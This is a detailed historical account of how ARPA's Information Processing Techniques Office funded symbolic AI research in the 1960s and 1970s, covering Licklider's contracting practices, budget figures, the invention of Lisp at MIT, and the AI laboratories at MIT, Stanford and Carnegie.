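# DARPA's Support for Lisp and Symbolic AI Research in the 1960s and 1970s

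## ARPA's computing office and how it paid for AI research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funds long-range, risky research for the United States Department of Defense. It added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. From 1962 its computing branch, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), supplied most of the money for artificial intelligence research in the United States. Most of that research in the 1960s and 1970s was in what is now called symbolic AI, and researchers wrote much of it in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy began developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958. IPTO had no laboratories of its own, so it funded universities and research companies, especially MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, on terms that were loose in the 1960s and grew tighter after about 1970.

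### Symbolic AI and its early backers

A symbolic program stores knowledge as symbols and reasons by applying explicit rules to them. A symbol can stand for a chess piece, a logical statement or a step in a plan. This was an unusual use for a computer in the 1950s, when most computers did arithmetic, but the ambition behind it was large. In 1955 McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

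By the summer of 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw had a working program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Trying every possible chain of steps would take far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but can fail. Because logical formulas change size as a program works on them, the three used list processing, which stores expressions of any shape in chains of linked memory cells that grow while the program runs. Their next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957, attempted to solve a range of puzzles the way a person would.

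Several backers paid for this early work. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, mainly to cover the academics' summer salaries and expenses, and companies paid for their own people. IBM took on McCarthy for a summer and then hired a physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a program that proved theorems in geometry, but the company soon lost interest. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy called what happened there in 1959 a "purge" and repeated a story that IBM thought machines as smart as people were bad for its image.

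The rest of the funding came from the military. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist through the RAND Corporation, the think tank it had set up after the Second World War, and also paid for the computer used for much of the programming. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research then supported most of Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon) until the early 1960s. At MIT, a general contract between the armed services and the university's electronics laboratory supported McCarthy and Minsky.

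The private sector therefore deserves only part of the credit that the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) gives it for launching the field. It can be credited with the workshop and with the reputations of Shannon and Rochester, which got two unknown young mathematicians a hearing. But the Air Force was paying for the research that Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth to report. The Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and the first Lisp all came before ARPA's computing office existed, so Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, overstates the office's role when he writes that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to it. But the field was still small before 1962. McCarthy remembered the projects at IBM and elsewhere as the work of two or three people without a computer of their own.

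### How ARPA came to fund computing

The Eisenhower administration created ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA spent most of its first full budget of about half a billion dollars on space projects, most of which soon passed to NASA and the armed services. By 1961 its budget was just over $200 million a year, and missile defence was its biggest task. It had also become a convenient agency for the Pentagon to assign problems that no other office handled.

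ARPA took on computing in June 1961, when the Pentagon's director of research and engineering handed it a large computer and a software company under the heading of Command and Control Research. The Air Force had bought the computer as a back-up for SAGE, its network of radars and computers for directing the defence against Soviet bombers, and then decided that it did not need the machine. The company, System Development Corporation of California, wrote software for the Air Force and was running short of work. Command and control means gathering information about one's own forces and the enemy's, deciding what to do, and sending out the orders. The first plans were for war-game scenarios and studies of how people and machines might share that work.

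In November 1961, the Institute for Defense Analyses finished a study commissioned by ARPA that already allowed for AI research. The study's ultimate goal was an automated command system. It warned that people commonly overestimated what computers could do at the time, and it recommended basic research on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making. It did not mention time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer interactively at once.

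ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, recruited J.C.R. Licklider to run ARPA's computing programme, and Licklider arrived in October 1962. Licklider was a psychologist who studied hearing. He had worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on how to present air-defence information to the people who had to act on it, then moved to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There he learned to program and hired McCarthy and Minsky as consultants. Ruina was busy with other things and mostly let him do as he liked.

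Licklider argued that a commander with a hard decision to make, like a scientist with a hard problem, thinks better with a computer that responds at once. Computers then usually ran in batches, with users handing in jobs and waiting in line for the results, which made it impossible to think a problem through with the machine. A computer fast enough to be a useful partner was too expensive for one person, so many people had to share it, an arrangement called time-sharing. Licklider concluded that better command and control depended on progress in interactive computing generally. Few specialists in command and control believed this at the time, and he later described what he had run as an interactive computing programme.

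Licklider had to argue for AI separately, and he did so cautiously. In his 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis", he granted that machines might one day do the thinking alone, but predicted a fairly long interim in which people and computers would achieve more together. In November 1962, a month after he took up the post, he presented "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control" at a military computing congress. In the paper, published in 1964, he argued that AI researchers happened to be working on problems that were also basic to command and control, and that their tools looked promising for military information processing. He did not promise an automated command system by any date. The National Research Council reads the paper as a claim that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which is stronger than what Licklider argued.

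An argument of that kind can justify nearly any good AI research, and Licklider and his successors used it broadly. They funded work on problem solving, human language, theorem proving, pattern recognition and even graphics as AI. Of the first nine organisations that Licklider funded, eight were working on time-sharing, and four received money for AI: MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Tech and System Development Corporation.

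Sources disagree on the office's first name and its starting date. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office*, a page in the agency's online timeline, has 1962, and so does Norberg. The date in SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in a shared catalogue of archives, is 1964, when ARPA split a joint office for behavioural science and command and control research into two. The dates fit together once one separates the assignment from the office and the office from its name. Command and Control Research came to ARPA as a project in June 1961, got its first director and its own agenda in October 1962, and took the name IPTO in 1964. The best founding date is 1962, and historians generally use the later name for the whole period. The terms of the directors, which apart from Licklider's arrival follow SNAC, were these:

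| Director | Term |
|---|---|
| J.C.R. Licklider | October 1962 – July 1964 |
| Ivan Sutherland | July 1964 – June 1966 |
| Robert Taylor | June 1966 – March 1969 |
| Lawrence Roberts | March 1969 – September 1973 |
| Alan Blue (acting) | until January 1974 |
| J.C.R. Licklider, second term | January 1974 – August 1975 |
| David Russell | from September 1975 |

ARPA's computing office funded AI under Licklider, Sutherland, Taylor and Roberts, but the reasons changed with the person in charge. Sutherland, who had made his name with an interactive drawing program, did not share Licklider's faith in partnership between people and computers. He argued that a laboratory designed to help mathematicians prove theorems would be useless if AI researchers ever built a machine that proved new ones by itself. He expected interest to move in the long run towards computers that sensed and acted on the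 world directly. Taylor and Roberts gave much of their attention to the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet.

### One contract, from request to report

The fullest account of how a contract worked comes from McCarthy, who described his dealings with the office after he moved to Stanford in the autumn of 1962. He gave this account to Aspray from memory more than 25 years later.

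McCarthy first asked Licklider for money to do AI. Licklider was reluctant because he felt the two had been too close at BBN. He had the same concern about BBN itself, and told its co-founder Leo Beranek to deal with the ARPA director's office instead. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers, but Licklider did not, and eventually gave him a small contract. McCarthy supposed it had paid for people, mostly students. A few years later he wanted a PDP-6, a new computer from Digital Equipment Corporation with enough memory for a large Lisp system. He estimated its cost as equivalent to about thirty years of one person's work. He applied again to fund it, as he recalled, after Sutherland had taken over.

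McCarthy's group would send ARPA a rather detailed proposal. ARPA would offer less than the group had asked for, but never said what to leave out. The contract described the work only very briefly. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a later DARPA programme, the governing document inside ARPA was the "ARPA Order", and the office could complete the process in weeks and sometimes in days.

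Another agency then handled the contract. McCarthy's favorite was Defense Supply Services Washington, which he guessed normally bought things like pencils and which never asked him any questions. A Navy office that later had the job was more trouble, especially over travel. Occasionally someone at ARPA noticed that Stanford had sent no reports lately. Stanford would then send some, but McCarthy saw no evidence that anyone read them.

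Licklider, who directed the office, gave a similar account in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988). He said he left it to bodies such as the Office of Naval Research to make sure progress reports were written, and that he had no official advisers. Strangers who came to the Pentagon with something to sell mostly met his deputy, a colonel named Cleven, and perhaps one in thirty or forty had anything worth funding. Approaching the office directly, as McCarthy did, worked best for people the director already knew.

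Accounts differ on how much control the office had over the research it funded. Newell, at Carnegie, remembered none. Once the money arrived, he said in an interview that Roland and Shiman quote, "we did what we thought was right with it". Norberg, who wrote the standard history of the office with Judy O'Neill, maintains that its programmes had specific objectives and were never general support for computing research. Both accounts can be true, because Licklider steered the research before he signed any contracts. He outlined the topics that interactive computing would require, several levels deep, and spread them across a network of contracts so that each group took on some part. He then brought the groups together often and let them argue late into the night. A researcher working under one contract would have noticed very little of this steering.

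The most favoured groups were known as "centres of excellence". Roland and Shiman count eight, each a university group with enough first-class researchers to open up new lines of work and train the next generation. At least three had generous sustaining contracts that came up for renewal every three years. The label was never exact. The National Research Council counts Stanford as the third such centre in AI, after MIT and Carnegie, but McCarthy thought that Carnegie had the title and Stanford did not, because ARPA funded computer science as a whole at Carnegie and only AI at his own laboratory. He believed that a colleague, Edward Feigenbaum, had once tried to get the broader funding and failed.

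ARPA also funded research outside computing on such loose terms. In the same years it was spending some $18 million a year on materials laboratories at twelve universities, and its official statement of that programme's purpose did not mention a military need. The Pentagon's budget separates basic research, done for the sake of knowledge (category 6.1), from work aimed at a military use (6.2 and above), and IPTO had programmes of both kinds. The distinction made little practical difference to the people spending the money in the 1960s. It began to matter at the end of the decade, when Congress started to ask why the Defense Department was paying for basic research at all.

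### How much money

The yearly totals for the whole office are the most reliable figures because ARPA had to defend its budget before Congress. They are not adjusted for inflation, and they cover time-sharing, graphics and networking as well as AI.

| Fiscal year | Office total |
|---|---|
| 1962 | $5.8 million |
| 1963 | $9 million |
| 1964 | $13 million |
| 1965 | $14 million |
| 1970s | about $30 million a year |

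All of the office's first-year money went to System Development Corporation and the surplus SAGE computer. By the time Licklider left in 1964, he had cut the company's funding to about a third of that and moved the emphasis to the universities. The office was still a small part of ARPA, with roughly a twentieth of the agency's budget in the mid-1960s, though its share had grown to about 15 per cent by the 1970s. ARPA's missile defence research cost about $110 million in 1962. SAGE cost billions in total, and running one surplus SAGE machine and paying its programmers for a year cost more than the whole of MIT's time-sharing and AI project did a little later.

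AI's share is much harder to establish. The best single figure is for that MIT project, Project MAC, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or a little under $800,000, according to the National Research Council. Another figure for the project in the mid-1960s is $3 million, which would put AI at $1 million if the proportion were the same. No similar estimate is possible for Carnegie because, as McCarthy pointed out, the AI money there was never separate from the money for computer science. Any total for the office's AI spending in the 1960s is therefore a reconstruction that depends on what one counts as AI.

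Licklider kept accounts by research topic so that he could work out how much money went to each subject across all the contracts, a method that baffled ARPA's accountants. Those accounts might have shown how much went to AI, but ARPA kept poor records, with especially large gaps before 1967. When Aspray interviewed McCarthy in 1989, the agency had only 56 cartons of papers from 25 years of the office's work.

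## The invention of Lisp at MIT and who paid for it, 1956–1962

McCarthy worked out the main ideas of Lisp between 1956 and 1958, and in the autumn of 1958 he began building it at MIT with two programmers and a few graduate students. The Army, Navy and Air Force supported the work through a general contract with an MIT laboratory, and IBM supplied the computer. Lisp already had an interpreter, a compiler and a manual when ARPA's computing office got its first director in October 1962.

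### IPL, FORTRAN and FLPL

McCarthy learned about list processing from Newell, Shaw and Simon. At Dartmouth in 1956 they described IPL 2 (Information Processing Language), in which they had written the Logic Theorist for RAND's Johnniac computer. McCarthy liked the lists but not the language, which was close to machine code. *History of Lisp* (McCarthy, 1979) attributes IPL's form to the loader its inventors happened to have, a program for putting other programs into memory.

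McCarthy preferred the approach of FORTRAN, a language IBM was then developing that let programmers write a calculation as a formula. In a formula, one function can go inside another, as in the square root of the sine of x. McCarthy saw that this was a good way to take expressions apart, because a function that extracts part of an expression can be applied to its own result to extract a smaller part. This is what he meant by wanting an "algebraic" language for lists.

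IBM gave McCarthy a chance to try the idea. As a consultant on Gelernter's geometry program, he advised the company to add list-processing functions to FORTRAN. People then thought a compiler for a new language would take many years of work, so extending FORTRAN looked like the quickest way to start. Gelernter and his colleague Carl Gerberich built the FORTRAN List Processing Language (FLPL) and used it successfully for the geometry program. In a letter to Herbert Stoyan, a computer scientist who was writing a history of Lisp, McCarthy (1976) named FORTRAN, FLPL and IPL as the parents of Lisp.

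FLPL and the first Lisp both relied on the layout of memory in the IBM 704. The memory consisted of 36-bit words, each identified by a 15-bit number called its address, which allowed for up to 32,768 words. Each word had two 15-bit fields, the "address" part and the "decrement" part, and the machine had special instructions for moving the contents of either one. A single word could therefore hold the addresses of two other words, with six bits left over.

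A word used in this way is a list cell. Its address part holds the address of an item on the list, and its decrement part holds the address of the cell for the next item. In the last cell, the decrement part holds the marker NIL instead. The cells can be anywhere in memory, so a program can lengthen a list by taking any unused cell and writing two addresses into it.

Programmers handle these cells with three functions. The function *car* ("contents of the address part of register") returns the first item of a list, and *cdr* ("contents of the decrement part of register") returns the rest. For the list (A B C), *car* returns A and *cdr* returns (B C). The function *cons*, short for "construct", builds lists. Given A and (B C), it takes an unused cell, writes their addresses into it and returns (A B C).

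McCarthy had thought of *cons* as a command that changed memory and returned no value. Gelernter and Gerberich noticed that it should return the address of the new cell. Programmers could then nest one *cons* inside another to build an expression of any shape in a single formula.

### The summer of 1958

FLPL had no good way to choose between cases. McCarthy found one while writing FORTRAN routines for legal chess moves at MIT, where he spent 1957–58 on a fellowship. He thought FORTRAN's IF statement was clumsy, so he wrote a function, XIF(M, N1, N2), whose value was N1 or N2 depending on whether M was zero. It shortened his programs, but FORTRAN calculated all three arguments before entering the function, including the one it would not use. McCarthy solved this with the conditional expression, in which the computer tests the condition first and calculates only the branch it needs.

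This saves time and also makes recursion, in which a function calls itself, safe. For example, the factorial of n is 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n times the factorial of n − 1. With a conditional expression, a computer working out a factorial stops at 0, whereas under the XIF rule it would first have to work out the factorial of −1, then of −2, and would never finish.

McCarthy also proposed conditional expressions for the international programming language that became ALGOL, but a 1958 meeting in Zurich rejected them. He later said this was because the idea was too unfamiliar and he had explained it badly. Herbert Stoyan, in *Early LISP History (1956-1959)*, accepts only the bad explanation as a reason.

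In the summer of 1958 McCarthy went to IBM as Rochester's guest and chose differentiating algebraic expressions as a sample problem. Several people had already written programs for it, and he wanted to find out what operations symbolic computing needed. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he explained that the textbook rule is already recursive. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives of its terms, so a program differentiating a sum has to call itself on each term.

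The exercise also called for a way to pass one function to another, so that a program could apply "differentiate" to every term of a list. McCarthy borrowed the lambda notation for this from a book by the logician Alonzo Church, though he said he did not understand the rest of the book.

McCarthy could not run the program that summer because FLPL allowed neither conditional expressions nor recursion. The IBM group was satisfied with FLPL and, as he recalled, argued that his additions were unnecessary. Changing FORTRAN itself would have been hard technically and politically, so he decided that he needed a new language.

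John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT in autumn 1958, with Steve Russell and Klim Maling as programmers. They planned to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, but the FORTRAN compiler had taken about 30 person-years, so they began by translating individual Lisp functions into the IBM 704's assembly code by hand. The name LISP first appears in a memo that Stoyan dates to the end of October 1958.

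### Differentiating an expression

By April 1959 the group had about twenty routines working. *Artificial Intelligence*, its progress report for that month by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, includes a differentiation function and applies it to x(x + a)y. Without the y, the example is short enough to follow in full.

In Lisp, an expression is a list with the operation first and the things it applies to after it. The expression x(x + a) becomes:

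`(TIMES X (PLUS X A))`

It takes up six cells, numbered here in place of real addresses:

```
cell 1           cell 2       cell 3
[ TIMES | 2 ] -> [ X | 3 ] -> [ 4 | NIL ]
                                |
                                v
                              [ PLUS | 5 ] -> [ X | 6 ] -> [ A | NIL ]
                              cell 4          cell 5       cell 6
```

The left half of each cell is its address part and the right half is its decrement part. A name such as TIMES stands for the address of the system's record for that symbol. The left half of cell 3 holds the address of another list, which is how one expression can contain another.

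The function in the report handles sums and products of any length. For sums and products of two parts it reduces to this:

```
diff[y; x] =
  [ atom[y]        → [ y = x → ONE;  T → ZERO ];
    car[y] = PLUS  → list[ PLUS; diff[second[y]; x]; diff[third[y]; x] ];
    car[y] = TIMES → list[ PLUS;
                           list[ TIMES; diff[second[y]; x]; third[y] ];
                           list[ TIMES; second[y]; diff[third[y]; x] ] ] ]
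```

Each arrow has a test on its left and a result on its right, and the computer uses the first result whose test is true. T means "true", so it works as "otherwise". *atom* checks whether y is a single symbol. *second* is the *car* of the *cdr*, *third* is the *car* of the *cdr* of the *cdr*, and *list* builds a list by applying *cons* repeatedly. The three cases are the rules in a calculus textbook: the derivative of x is 1 and that of any other symbol is 0, the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the derivative of uv is u′v + uv′.

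Applied to (TIMES X (PLUS X A)), the function works as follows:

1. The list begins with TIMES, so the product rule applies. The computer needs the derivatives of X and of (PLUS X A).
2. X is a single symbol and is the variable, so its derivative is ONE.
3. (PLUS X A) begins with PLUS, so the sum rule applies. The computer needs the derivatives of X and of A.
4. X gives ONE again. A is a different symbol and gives ZERO. The derivative of the sum is (PLUS ONE ZERO).
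5. The computer can now complete the product rule from step 1, and the answer is (PLUS (TIMES ONE (PLUS X A)) (TIMES X (PLUS ONE ZERO))).

In ordinary notation the answer is 1·(x + a) + x·(1 + 0), which the function does not simplify to 2x + a. In November 1958 Rochester, a visiting professor at MIT in 1958–59, wrote a separate program for simplifying expressions. Stoyan considers it the first such program.

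At step 3, the computer pauses the product to work on the sum. It has to store the unfinished work, and do so again at each further level of nesting. The MIT group reserved a block of memory for this, called the "public push-down list". Each call to a recursive function used the list to save any values it might overwrite, then restored them when it ended. IPL programmers had to write the instructions for saving and restoring values themselves.

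FORTRAN was poorly suited to nearly every part of this calculation. It did not allow a function to call itself. It was designed for blocks of storage of a fixed size, but a programmer cannot predict how long a derivative will be. In this example, an expression of six cells has a derivative of fifteen. A program that stored formulas as ordinary text would also have to analyse each one to tell whether it was a sum or a product, whereas in Lisp the first item on the list identifies the operation.

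The same advantages apply to logic. The sentence "for all x, P(x) or Q(x, y)" becomes (ALL (X) (OR (P X) (Q X Y))), and a program can again identify the type of sentence from its first symbol. A basic step in reasoning is to check whether a sentence fits a general pattern. The report includes a short recursive function, *inst*, that compares the pattern (IMPLY X Y) with the sentence (IMPLY (OR A B) (AND B C)). They match if X is (OR A B) and Y is (AND B C).

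McCarthy wanted Lisp mainly for the Advice Taker, a program he proposed in 1958. Its users would tell it facts in a formal language, and it would decide what to do by drawing logical conclusions from them. To do this, it would need to take apart and assemble sentences of unpredictable size.

In all the early versions of Lisp, numerical calculations took 10 to 100 times as long as in FORTRAN. FORTRAN's shortcomings did not rule out AI research, since Gelernter's geometry program ran in FLPL without recursion.

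### Programs as lists, and *eval*

The definition of *diff* above is in the notation McCarthy meant programmers to use. He called such formulas M-expressions and made them look as much like FORTRAN as he could. The data were S-expressions, or symbolic expressions, such as (PLUS X A).

He then wanted to show mathematicians that Lisp was a neater way to describe computation than the Turing machine, the imaginary device that logicians used for the purpose. A standard result about Turing machines is that one of them, the universal machine, can imitate any other if it is given a description of it. McCarthy set out to write a universal function in Lisp, which meant that Lisp functions had to be able to take other Lisp functions as data. He therefore needed a way to write functions as lists. The function *second*, for example, becomes:

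`(LAMBDA (X) (CAR (CDR X)))`

LAMBDA marks the list as a function, (X) names its variable, and the rest is the calculation to carry out.

The universal function was *eval*, along with a companion called *apply*. *Eval* takes an expression and a list that pairs variables with their values. If the expression is a single symbol, the computer looks up its value on the list. If it begins with CAR, CDR or CONS, the computer evaluates what follows and then performs the operation. If it begins with COND, for a conditional expression, the computer evaluates the tests in order until one is true. If it begins with a LAMBDA expression, the computer adds a pair to the list for each variable and then evaluates the body of the function. If it begins with QUOTE, the value is what follows, unevaluated.

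To apply *second* to (A B C), the computer pairs X with (A B C) and evaluates (CAR (CDR X)). It first looks up the value of X, which is (A B C), so (CDR X) is (B C) and the answer is B. The definition of *eval* and its helper functions fits on about a page.

McCarthy meant *eval* for readers. Russell saw that if he translated it into machine code by hand, as he had done with other functions, the 704 could run any Lisp program written as a list. McCarthy recalled telling him, "you're confusing theory with practice". Russell went ahead anyway, which gave the group an interpreter, a program that runs other programs without first translating them.

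Stoyan repeats this story but has doubts about it. A simple form of *apply* was already in the October 1958 memo, and one member of the group remembered that an interpreter was working that November. A December 1958 report describes such a routine as written but not yet debugged. Yet the earliest full version on paper, from 4 March 1959, has errors that a few test runs should have exposed. *apply* was running by April 1959.

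Stoyan takes the errors as evidence that the March version was the first real interpreter. If so, Russell did his work in the spring of 1959, after the group had been moving towards an interpreter for months. McCarthy conceded in *Of Historical Interest*, a page on his website, that Stoyan's reading of the documents was more accurate than his own memory. Neither disputes that Russell did the coding.

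The interpreter also settled Lisp's syntax. The group still expected to switch to M-expressions, but nobody ever finished defining them. New programmers learned to write programs directly as lists and came to prefer that notation. Several choices that McCarthy had made lightly for a theoretical paper became permanent, including a form of COND with unnecessary parentheses.

### Garbage collection

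The derivative in the example takes up fifteen cells, but only twelve of them are new. The product rule uses (PLUS X A) unchanged, so the answer shares cells 4, 5 and 6 with the original expression. If the program no longer needs the original, only cells 1, 2 and 3 can be erased. Erasing the whole expression would destroy part of the answer.

IPL and FLPL programmers had to keep track of which lists to erase. McCarthy did not want to clutter his definition of differentiation with instructions for erasing lists. He considered storing in each cell a count of the other cells that pointed to it, but the six spare bits in a 704 word were too few and were not next to each other.

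He chose to let the waste build up. Lisp began with about 15,000 free cells, enough for some 1,250 derivatives the size of the example. When the cells ran out, the program stopped and reclaimed cells in two passes. In the first pass, it started from the places where it kept the addresses of lists in use, followed every chain of *car* and *cdr*, and marked each cell it reached by making its sign negative. In the second pass, it went through the whole list area, returned every unmarked cell to the free list, and removed the marks from the rest. The process, now known as garbage collection, took several seconds, so it was worthwhile only if it recovered thousands of cells.

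The April 1959 report describes all this, but Daniel Edwards, a student, did not write the first working garbage collector until June or July. Two members of the group remembered the idea as coming from a colleague named Silver. McCarthy talked to Silver and then persuaded Stoyan that the idea was McCarthy's own.

Garbage collection interrupted an early public demonstration of Lisp at MIT in 1960 or 1961. McCarthy was running Lisp from a typewriter terminal for industrial visitors when it ran out of free cells. The terminal printed a notice that the garbage collector had been called, then began printing a page of statistics at ten characters a second. Nobody had told the visitors about the garbage collector, and the printing used up the rest of the time.

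### LISP 1, LISP 1.5 and their first users

Phyllis Fox wrote the LISP 1 manual (McCarthy, Brayton and colleagues, 1960), which came out in March 1960, the month before McCarthy's theoretical paper appeared in a journal. The manual already mentions uses in calculus, circuit theory, logic and AI. LISP 1.5 followed on IBM's newer 709 and 7090 computers. Its first manual (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1961) is from July 1961, and the better-known edition is from August 1962. McCarthy regarded LISP 1.5 as a stopgap that fixed only the worst faults until a planned LISP 2. It stored numbers properly, whereas LISP 1 had stored each number as a list. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote its compiler in Lisp, then produced the compiler's machine code by running it under the interpreter on its own source code.

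The first serious users of Lisp were engineers. In 1959, Rochester and a student, S.H. Goldberg, began work on programs that took a description of an electrical network and produced formulas for its properties. A numerical program could give the answer for only one set of component values at a time.

Two doctoral students of the AI group used Lisp for problems closer to McCarthy's own interests. James Slagle, whom Minsky supervised, wrote SAINT, a program that solved integration problems from first-year calculus. Integration is much harder to program than differentiation because no short set of rules covers every case. Like the Logic Theorist, SAINT was a heuristic program, and it had to search for a method that worked. Slagle finished his thesis in May 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, a catalogue of early Lisp documents. Paul Abrahams wrote a program that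 checked mathematical proofs. He described it in a January 1961 memo and later made it the subject of his thesis.

### Who paid

The MIT project began with a hallway conversation, and nobody ever wrote a proposal for it. McCarthy and Minsky had just decided they wanted an AI project when they met Jerome Wiesner, the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. He asked what they needed, and they said a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch (a machine for preparing punched cards). Wiesner asked whether they would also take six mathematics graduate students, because he had promised to support them and had nothing for them to do.

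Wiesner could agree immediately because his laboratory had a contract with the armed services that let him start almost any project he found scientifically interesting. The story comes from McCarthy, who told it at least three times between 1979 and 2007 with small variations. Stoyan's history includes the same programmers, secretary and students.

The project was founded in 1958. McCarthy always gave that year, Stoyan dates the founding to 1 September 1958, and the project's first memo is from that month. The National Research Council gives 1958 in one passage but September 1957 in another, perhaps because McCarthy had just arrived at MIT on his fellowship then.

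IBM also contributed a good deal. It gave MIT the 704 on the understanding that MIT would use it for one shift a day, other New England colleges for another and IBM for the third. It also paid for FLPL and invited McCarthy for the summer when he worked out what the new language needed. In 1956 he had thought IBM was the company most likely to pursue AI vigorously.

IBM's support ended in about 1960, just as Lisp was becoming usable. According to the National Research Council, an internal report from around that year argued strongly against broad support for AI, though work on checkers and chess continued. McCarthy, however, told Aspray that IBM had officially done no AI between 1959 and 1983. He partly blamed a philosopher there who thought that AI could never work. He also connected the decision with a company slogan, "data processing, not computing", which was meant to make computers seem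 familiar to businesses.

The MIT group acknowledged its funding in its publications. The April 1959 report credits the Research Laboratory of Electronics and MIT's Computation Center. The *LISP 1.5 Programmer's Manual* (McCarthy, Abrahams and colleagues, August 1962) gives the fullest account. It lists the Army, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which shared the laboratory's main contract. It also lists grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, but does not mention ARPA.

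ARPA, later DARPA, therefore did not fund the creation of Lisp. The missing acknowledgement does not prove this on its own, because ARPA often paid for research through contracts that other parts of the Pentagon managed. The dates are stronger evidence, since ARPA had no computing programme until June 1961, and Licklider, who turned that programme towards the universities, arrived two months after the 1962 manual. McCarthy told Aspray that the agreement with Wiesner came "before DARPA", which is slightly wrong, because ARPA had existed for some months by September 1958.

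The broader claim that the military paid for Lisp is largely true. The Air Force had paid for IPL, and the three services supported the laboratory that employed Lisp's programmers. But they did not ask for a list-processing language, and Wiesner had spent their money as freely as ARPA's computing office later would. ARPA money reached Lisp soon afterwards. By December 1963, Minsky and Edwards were writing memos under the heading of Project MAC, which ARPA funded, on extending Lisp's memory.

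## The laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in the 1960s

ARPA supported AI at three universities in the 1960s, on different terms. At MIT, it funded the AI group as part of Project MAC, a large time-sharing project. Stanford had a contract for AI alone. At Carnegie, ARPA funded computer science in general, including Newell and Simon's research. It supervised all three lightly. Its money paid mainly for computers, staff and students. Some of the best-known research had started under other sponsors.

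### MIT: a share of Project MAC

Project MAC started in July 1963 under Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering. The name stood for both "multiple-access computer" and "machine-aided cognition", and the main goal was time-sharing. McCarthy had proposed a time-sharing system in a memo of January 1959, and his colleague Fernando Corbató had demonstrated one on MIT's main computer before Licklider joined ARPA. But the whole university used that computer, and McCarthy told Aspray there was no prospect of converting it to time-sharing. MIT could do time-sharing properly only after ARPA supplied a separate machine.

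McCarthy had left by then. He had headed a committee on MIT's future computing needs, which wanted to invite manufacturers to bid to supply a suitable computer. IBM persuaded MIT's president to wait and then did nothing. McCarthy was then asked for a new study of the demand for time-sharing, which he compared to asking ditchdiggers whether they needed steam shovels. He moved to Stanford.

Accounts differ on who started Project MAC. McCarthy had heard that Licklider practically forced it on MIT, but Fano described a more equal arrangement. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum recalled Fano saying at the project's 25th anniversary that it began with a handshake between Fano and Licklider.

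According to the National Research Council, a third of Project MAC's budget went to AI, with few specific objectives attached. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) repeats the Council's figure, so there is only one estimate. Minsky led the AI group, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, soon joined him.

MIT's AI group had its own PDP-6, and many of its programmers did not want to share it. McCarthy recalled threats to destroy the machine if anyone put time-sharing on it. The programmers eventually wrote their own system and named it the Incompatible Timesharing System, a joke about Corbató's Compatible Time-Sharing System. The group never got along well with the rest of Project MAC, and in 1970 it became a separate laboratory.

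### Stanford: a contract for AI alone

ARPA began supporting McCarthy's six-person project at Stanford on 15 June 1963. His first computer there was a small PDP-1 that Digital Equipment Corporation more or less gave him. A grant, which he thought came from the National Science Foundation, paid to expand it for time-sharing and computer-aided teaching. McCarthy thought the most interesting AI work on that machine was Raj Reddy's thesis on speech recognition, which needed only a microphone and a device to digitize its signal.

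The project grew sharply in 1965, when ARPA agreed to pay for a PDP-6. Stanford University's memorial notice, *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, puts the cost of the new computer facility at a million dollars. McCarthy said the machine cost as much as about 30 years of one person's work. If he was right, a year of work cost roughly $33,000, which seems high for a salary but reasonable with overheads.

McCarthy wanted the PDP-6 for robotics as well as for the extra memory it would give Lisp. Researchers in pattern recognition usually tried to classify objects by checking for a list of features. McCarthy argued that this was not enough for a robot that had to pick something up, because it also needed to know the object's shape and how its parts fitted together. His slogan was "Description, not mere discrimination." His first proposal predicted, far too optimistically, that within a couple of years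 a robot would be assembling a Heathkit, an electronics kit with wires to solder.

The PDP-6 arrived in June 1966. Stanford housed the project five miles from the computer science department, in a laboratory that a telephone company had abandoned when it was almost finished. McCarthy said he "sort of announced" the AI laboratory and appointed himself director. His group grew from 15 people at the start of 1965 to just over 100 by early 1968, though ARPA supported only about half of them. Other agencies paid for some of the rest, including a group funded by the National Institute of Mental Health that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby brought with him.

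Stanford's AI project spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money in its first ten years. About 43 per cent went on staff, 26 per cent on computers and other equipment, 23 per cent on the university's indirect costs and the rest on other running expenses. Yearly spending rose over the decade. *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) requested $1,975,859 for 18 months, or about $1.3 million a year.

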